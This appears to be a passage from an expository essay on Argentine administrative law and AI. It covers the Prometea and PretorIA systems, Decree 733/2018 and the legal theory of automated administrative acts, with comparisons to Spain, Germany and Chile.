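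The system also risks repeating the office's mistakes, because it proposes what the office did before. The office has one safeguard, which is to compare the highest court's rulings with the prosecution service's own position. This can reveal that a template is out of date. Corvalán's office continued to make these comparisons in 2024, according to that year's annual report from the city's prosecution service, the Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires.

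### Prometea and PretorIA by 2026

By 2025, according to Vazquez, Prometea was still used mainly in the prosecution service, for tasks such as analysing official court requests and uploading documents to a blockchain. These tasks are more modest than predicting the outcome of a case. The Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires reports that Corvalán's office signed 820 opinions in 2024, fewer than in 2016. The drop does not show that Prometea failed, because output depends on how many cases arrive. But in the same passage, the Ministerio attributes the faster handling of cases to digital files and does not mention Prometea.

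The service has since looked for outside help with artificial intelligence. On 28 July 2026 its evaluation committee recommended awarding Datacloud S.A., the only bidder, a consultancy contract worth about 180 million pesos. The *Dictamen de la Comisión Evaluadora de Ofertas Nº 13/2026* (2026) does not mention Prometea either.

Prometea's best-known foreign trial was in Colombia, where anyone can bring a *tutela*, a fast claim to protect fundamental rights. The Constitutional Court chooses which tutela rulings to review. Corvalán wrote that the court received 2,700 tutelas a day and that Prometea cut the time to select urgent ones from 96 days to two minutes. But fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's artificial intelligence initiative, listed the Colombian version as still in development. The two-minute figure therefore probably comes from a trial, and it excludes the time people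 need to check the selection.

The court went on to develop PretorIA. Aponte Fonseca's *Tensiones y realidades sobre la vulneración de los derechos fundamentales* treats it as Prometea under a new name. *IA e inclusión*, a critical report by the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, disagrees and has a chapter entitled "PretorIA no es Prometea". It describes PretorIA as a project in development to make the selection of tutelas more efficient. If so, Prometea's results are weak evidence of how well PretorIA works. The need for such a tool has grown. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) cites a press report in which the court's president, Paola Meneses, says 5,000 tutelas arrive for selection each day.

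### The four bars and language models

Corvalán wrote before language models, which generate text from patterns learned from vast amounts of writing, became common office tools. They can hold the kind of conversation he wanted from an intelligent interface, but they are a poor fit for the conditions he set for using artificial intelligence.

| Bar | Template system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
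| Closed code or black box | Passes if the code is open | The leading commercial models are closed, and open ones remain hard to understand |
| No traceability | A log can show each rule and template used | A log can show the request, sources and model version, but not how the model reached its answer |
| No off button | The office can stop using it | The office can stop using it |
| Unlawful distinctions | Inspectors can read the rules | Inspectors have to test many outputs for unequal treatment |

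A model can also write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not match the process that produced it. Read strictly, the first two prohibitions exclude today's language models from any work that affects fundamental rights, with no exception for systems whose output a person checks. An office could still use a model to correct spelling or translate a notice, but not to assess a claim for housing or medical treatment.

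Corvalán's later work is more permissive. He was co-director of the University of Buenos Aires law faculty's artificial intelligence laboratory when he wrote the 2020 article. In 2023 the laboratory published guidelines on using ChatGPT and other generative systems in the courts. According to Vazquez, they recommend responsible use by judges and staff. The federal board of Argentina's high courts also backed a national pilot to assess the benefits and risks. Issuing guidelines for ChatGPT implies that a court may use a closed and opaque system under certain conditions. This is a sensible response to tools that judges were already adopting, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2018 prohibitions unless the guidelines keep such systems away from the substance of cases.

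### The amount of human intervention

If opaque systems are allowed, human review is the main safeguard. Corvalán ends the 2018 article by asking how much human intervention a result needs to be legitimate and respect people's rights. He leaves this question for future work and sets no threshold.

His account of Prometea does not include a threshold either. Suppose one lawyer reads the whole housing file, compares it with the draft and rewrites two paragraphs, while another checks the names and dates and passes the draft on for signature. Both have controlled the draft in the sense of the article, but only the first would notice that the family has a disabled child and that the template does not account for this. A usable threshold would have to cover what the reviewer must read and whether she has the time and authority to reject the draft.

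In 2020 Corvalán wrote that systems deciding on their own "cannot be the rule", which allows exceptions he did not define. The same article lists full automation among Prometea's functions, where a program generates a document without human intervention.

Colombia's Constitutional Court faced the question after a judge in Cartagena used ChatGPT in a ruling on a disabled child's healthcare. The court's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) allows judges to use such tools as support, but not to replace their own reasoning. This standard is clearer than Corvalán's open question, although it does not settle how closely a judge must check a draft she did not write.

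## 2018 and 2019: full digital processing and automated administrative acts

In August 2018 President Macri signed the Ministerio de Modernización's *Decreto 733/2018* (2018), whose title describes processing that is complete, remote, simple, automatic and instantaneous. The decree made the amount of human intervention a practical question for Argentina's national administration. Full digital processing (*tramitación digital completa*) eliminates paper and office visits, but an official may still decide the case. In an automated administrative act, a computer system produces the decision without an official deciding the individual case.

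### The five words of the decree

The decree does not define its five adjectives, but most of them correspond to duties in its articles.

| Word | Duty in the articles |
|---|---|
| Complete | Bodies produce every document, file, notice and administrative act in GDE, the state's electronic document system, and keep all registers electronically |
| Remote | No body may demand paper; if a citizen chooses to hand some in, the office must digitise it immediately |
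| Simple | Every procedure for citizens has a rule that governs it and sets a maximum time, and the administration asks for each document only once |
| Automatic | The national administration lists its most requested procedures within 90 days, for processing as "closed workflows" |
| Instantaneous | No article sets such a duty, and the maximum times assume that some decisions will take a while |

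These duties applied to the national administration from 15 August 2018, a week after Macri signed the decree. State companies, trust funds and other national public entities had until 1 January 2019, though the Ministerio de Modernización could grant exceptions. The decree also exempted cases where digital processing was technically impossible. Congress, the courts, the provinces and the City of Buenos Aires were only invited to do the same, so the decree did not bind the prosecution service where Corvalán worked.

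Little in the decree supports the word "automatic." A closed workflow fixes the order of the steps, but officials can still carry out each one. Only the recitals mention artificial intelligence and "rule engines" (programs that apply if-then conditions) as ways to automate as many decisions as possible. Recitals explain why a government issues a decree but impose no duties themselves.

Stringhini (2018), in *Administración Pública Inteligente*, reports that Resolution 111/2019 set measurable standards for a "simple" procedure. An online procedure may have no more than 40 data fields, must take no more than 20 minutes and must be available at all hours. An in-person procedure must require only one visit. Many people still needed the in-person option. By her figures for late 2018, 80.3% of Argentine households had internet access and 63% had a computer.

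### Corvalán's commentary on the decree

On 17 August 2018 the legal publisher La Ley published Corvalán's commentary *Hacia una Administración Pública 4.0: digital y basada en inteligencia artificial*, which gave his programme its name. The label also appears in European administrative law, where Galetta, in *Derechos y garantías concretas respecto del uso por los poderes públicos*, uses it in a question about data and public administration.

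Stringhini, a member of Corvalán's team, lists the La Ley article without summarising it. She does describe a shorter commentary that she and Corvalán published four days later, and the views reported here come from her account of it. She and Corvalán thought that time limits would reduce delay, although the decree sets no penalty for missing them. They also welcomed what they called a kind of "positive digital silence", in which a citizen's case continues even if one public body asks another for information and gets no reply.

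This silence moves the file forward but does not grant the application. The decree has no rule for whether silence should count as payment or non-payment. An official who hears nothing from the tax agency can telephone or ask the applicant, but a program must record silence as one or the other. If it records payment, it will favour some debtors, and if it records non-payment, it will refuse people who have paid.

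Diana (2018), in *El derecho administrativo frente a los cambios en la gestión pública*, connected the new rules with Corvalán's earlier principles of transparency, traceability and non-discrimination, and warned that rapid digital government could leave "digital illiterates" behind. The legal construction of the automated act is easier to follow in other authors, above all Federico Lacava, whose 2019 article later Argentine writers use as a starting point.

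### One renewal in three procedures

Suppose the woman with the amateur radio licence wants to renew it, and renewal depends on three fixed requirements. She must apply before the licence expires, pay the fee and owe no fines for interference.

| Step | Paper file | Electronic file | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | She brings a form and certificates to the counter | She uploads them to the filing platform | She confirms her request on the platform |
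| Checking | An employee reads the certificates | An employee reads the documents on a screen | A program queries the licence, payment and fines registers |
| Decision | The director signs by hand | The director signs digitally | The program issues the renewal if all three answers are positive |
| Notice | A letter arrives | A notice appears in her account | A notice appears in her account within seconds |

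The electronic file saves people a trip, but staff still do the same work. Stringhini gives an example from a purchasing office in the Buenos Aires city government. The whole procedure was already digital, but preparing the tender documents and the act that opened the bidding still took an average of 29 days, 670 clicks and 60 open windows.

Carullo (2022), in *Acto administrativo automático en el procedimiento tributario*, follows Lacava in separating these two situations. An act is electronic in form when an official decides its content and a computer records it, and electronic in its making when the program determines the content. In the second case, people first translate the legal conditions into software, which then applies them to the facts of each case. In the third column of the table, the human decision therefore comes earlier, when somebody defines what counts as "paid" or "before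 expiry". Any legal opinion that an ordinary act may require would also have to come at that stage, because nobody reviews the individual file.

### The elements of an automated act

The regulator keeps its competence because the law gives the power to the body, not to whoever writes the program. The program's status is less clear, and Antik describes two positions on it in *Informe nacional de Argentina*. In the first, the program is a general administrative act, because it contains decisions for an indefinite number of future cases. In the second, it is merely a tool, because a programmer without public power wrote it in a language most citizens cannot understand.

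The choice affects who may approve the program. Carullo reports that Filgueiras Júnior, drawing on Brazilian law, regards such programs as general rules. On this view, only an authority that can make general rules may adopt one. A department head with delegated power to sign individual renewals, for example, could not approve software that issues thousands of them.

Filgueiras Júnior and Carullo also disagree about the will behind the act. Filgueiras Júnior would remove will from the definition, since no official wills the particular result. Carullo agrees with Lacava that the relevant will is that of the procedure, which several offices form together, not the signer's state of mind. Carullo's view fits Argentine law better now that article 7 of Law 19.549 lists will among the elements of an act.

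Reasons are easy to give in the renewal, because the text can cite the rule, the three facts, the register that supplied each fact and the time of the query. Lacava adds that the administration should approve and publish the program beforehand, so that people can see how it turned the legal rule into instructions. A statement such as "the system rejected the application" would not meet the requirement to give reasons, because the applicant could not tell which fact to dispute.

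The signature is a harder problem, because under the 2016 rules a system certificate is not enough for an administrative act. If the director signs each renewal, even in batches, the act formally has a human author. If nobody signs, the regulator needs a rule that accepts an institutional seal in place of the official's signature. A digital signature proves who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signatory considered the case.

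For errors, Rabán and Sá Zeichen rely on the principle in the Ibero-American charter on electronic government that the state answers for electronic acts as it does for traditional ones. Antik similarly holds that the administration is directly liable, without proof of fault, and that outside suppliers and the officials who approved or supervised the system may also be liable. If the radio operator loses her licence because of an outdated fines register, she can claim against the state without first finding out whether the mistake was in the register or the code.

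She can appeal through the ordinary administrative remedies and then go to the federal administrative courts. Antik adds two faster routes: *amparo*, an urgent action to protect constitutional rights, and *habeas data*, an action over personal data. None of these requires a new institution. But an appeal is a safeguard only if someone with the power to change the result reads it. A reviewer who runs the same query on the same register will repeat the error.

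### From three facts to "social need"

Now suppose the applicant runs a community station, and the third requirement is that she show the station meets a "social need", rather than that she has no fines.

The program can count the other stations in the area, the residents and the hours of local news, but it cannot work out from those numbers how much each should matter. One official may renew the licence because the station is the only one that broadcasts in an Indigenous language. Another may prefer a station with more listeners. Either decision could be lawful if the official gives reasons that fit the facts and the purpose of the power.

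The regulator could make the requirement programmable by defining social need as the absence of another station within 30 kilometres. It would still exercise discretion, but only once, for everybody, when it chose the distance. A station 29 kilometres from a commercial broadcaster would lose its licence whatever its audience, and no official would have considered whether the case deserved an exception. A published general rule of this kind may be legitimate, and it treats like cases alike, but a distance that a programmer picks to get the software working has no such justification.

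Carullo accepts automated acts for regulated powers but thinks their use for discretionary ones needs more debate. Antik would consider artificial intelligence in discretionary decisions if the system is explainable, responsibility is clear and human supervision is more than a formality. In the radio case, a sensible division would have the program check the date and the fee and an official judge social need.

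### Spain, Germany and Chile

Spain has a general rule on responsibility in article 41 of Law 40/2015, which Carullo quotes. The article defines automated administrative action as an act or step that an administration carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct intervention of a public employee. Before using such action, the administration must name the bodies in charge of specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, of auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body responsible if someone challenges the result, so the radio operator would know from the start where to appeal. The definition covers preparatory steps as well as final acts and does not by itself exclude discretionary decisions.

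Germany sets that boundary in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. The section, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The renewal with three fixed requirements could qualify once a rule authorised automation, but not the version with "social need".

Chile is closer to Argentina. A 2019 law requires administrative procedures to use electronic means, on a gradual timetable that now runs to 2027, but it does not mention artificial intelligence. Martínez Cofré (2025), in *Desafíos de la Transformación Digital del Estado*, concludes that public bodies may lawfully use AI in their procedures, but that the legislature must fill the remaining gaps. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his starting point, the Chilean rule that public bodies have only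 the powers the law expressly gives them, because a duty to use electronic documents is quite different from a power to let software decide.

He also cites a study of automated decision systems in the Chilean administration, which found that about 77% used personal data and fewer than 20% had information available on the institutions' websites. González Bañados (2025), writing in *Algoritmos en el Estado* as president of Chile's transparency council, says the council's recommendations aim to ensure that citizens can know how algorithms assist decisions and can dispute the results.

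### Objections to automation by decree

Stringhini herself made the main argument against relying on Decree 733/2018 in an article submitted in late 2019. She wrote that rules issued by the executive were not enough and that Argentina needed a new administrative procedure statute to regulate intelligent systems, the powers of officials and the rights of citizens. The decree's legal basis supports her argument, because the president's constitutional position as head of the administration suits instructions about how offices work but is a weak basis for changing the conditions under which the state may refuse or punish.

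Defenders of existing law reply that automation changes less than it seems to. Gambier, in *En tiempos de la inteligencia artificial*, sees no need yet for new legal categories, because the algorithm changes how a decision is reached and not its substance. Carullo notes that citizens and the administration have long dealt with each other through automatic acts, and rejects the idea that these need specific rules to count as administrative acts. This reply is convincing for the successful renewal, since the applicant gets what the law already entitles her to. It is much weaker for a refusal, because the process of reaching that decision includes her chance to be heard.

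A second concern is that the effective rule may be written in code that nobody outside the office can read. Clusellas, Martelli and Martelo, officials who led the national reform, raised a similar concern in *Un gobierno inteligente* (2019), arguing that systems built on databases of transactions are hard to audit and can create a new kind of opacity. They preferred signed electronic documents because an ordinary citizen can read the reasons in them. A signed notice of refusal helps, but it does not reveal a wrong instruction earlier in the program. In 2017 an Italian court went further and recognised a right of access to the algorithm that the education ministry had used to transfer teachers between provinces. For a renewal with three conditions, the regulator could publish the conditions in plain language together with the code.

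The risk to hearing rights already exists in Argentine customs law. The Customs Code requires the suspension of importers, exporters, brokers and carriers "without further procedure" after certain events, such as a criminal indictment. Carullo describes a 2018 case in which the firm Marítima Heinlein learned of its suspension through an electronic notice. It complained that there was no administrative act to appeal, and the customs authority treated the suspension as a mere computer event. The federal administrative appeals court held that the suspension followed directly from the law and protected the security of the customs service, so the absence of an act was not a defect.

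Carullo disagrees and classifies these suspensions as automated punitive acts. His classification would give the firm the guarantees that go with an administrative act, including stated reasons and a clear decision to appeal. The suspensions may not be fully automatic, however, since under the notification rules he quotes, customs staff enter the reason and attach a scanned copy of the act. Even so, the ruling shows that calling a measure "automatic" can leave a person with no decision to contest.

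Fixed rules can also be unjust when a system applies them correctly. In 2001 and 2002 the Argentine Supreme Court found it unconstitutional to suspend importers and exporters for being in insolvency proceedings. A program that correctly applied the rule would have suspended every firm in such proceedings. Carullo reports that the Court's rulings and criticism from legal writers led the government to rewrite the provision in 2003.

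### Argentine law and practice by December 2026

Decree 733/2018 was still part of the legal framework in Antik's report, the most recent full account, which dates from after September 2025. She finds nothing in the Constitution or in statute that expressly authorises the national administration to make individual decisions by algorithm without human intervention. Her account therefore still applies in December 2026, unless a rule of the past year has changed the position.

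The 2024 reform of Law 19.549 by Law 27.742 gave a statutory basis to the electronic file and to the rule that the administration should ask for a document only once, but not to the automated decision. Nuccitelli (2025), in *Argentina 4.0*, reports that administrative acts may now take graphic, electronic or digital form, and that citizens need not present documents the administration already holds. The reform also strengthened the case for hearing people before making a decision. Antik quotes the new article 1 bis, which guarantees the right to be heard before an act that affects one's rights and to receive a decision within a reasonable time.

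Article 20 of the data protection law of 2000 bars administrative acts that assess human conduct from relying solely on computer processing that produces a profile of the person. An act that breaks this rule is void beyond repair. The ban does not cover the simple renewal, because a payment record is not a personality profile. It would cover a program that refused licences to applicants it scored as untrustworthy. It probably would not cover a judgement about the "social need" of a station, which concerns the service and not the applicant's character, so the ban does not protect every discretionary decision from automation.

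In practice, computers mostly support officials. Antik lists pension calculations, family allowances and automated traffic fines as the main uses. Nearly all are regulated and simple, and she finds no significant case of an automated discretionary act. She is more worried about the tax and customs agency, whose systems profile taxpayers and can trigger inspections without fully guaranteeing their right to a defence. No specialised body audits public algorithms. Nuccitelli places the national state mainly at the "electronic administration" stage, two levels below automated administration on the Inter-American Development Bank's scale.

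Several bills on artificial intelligence reached Congress in 2024, but none had become law when Antik wrote, and the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2025) was still calling for unified regulation. The province of Santa Fe acted first, with a constitution of September 2025 that requires an instance of human intervention in automated decisions that significantly affect fundamental rights. As Antik describes it, the clause does not specify whether a person must take part before the decision or only when somebody appeals.
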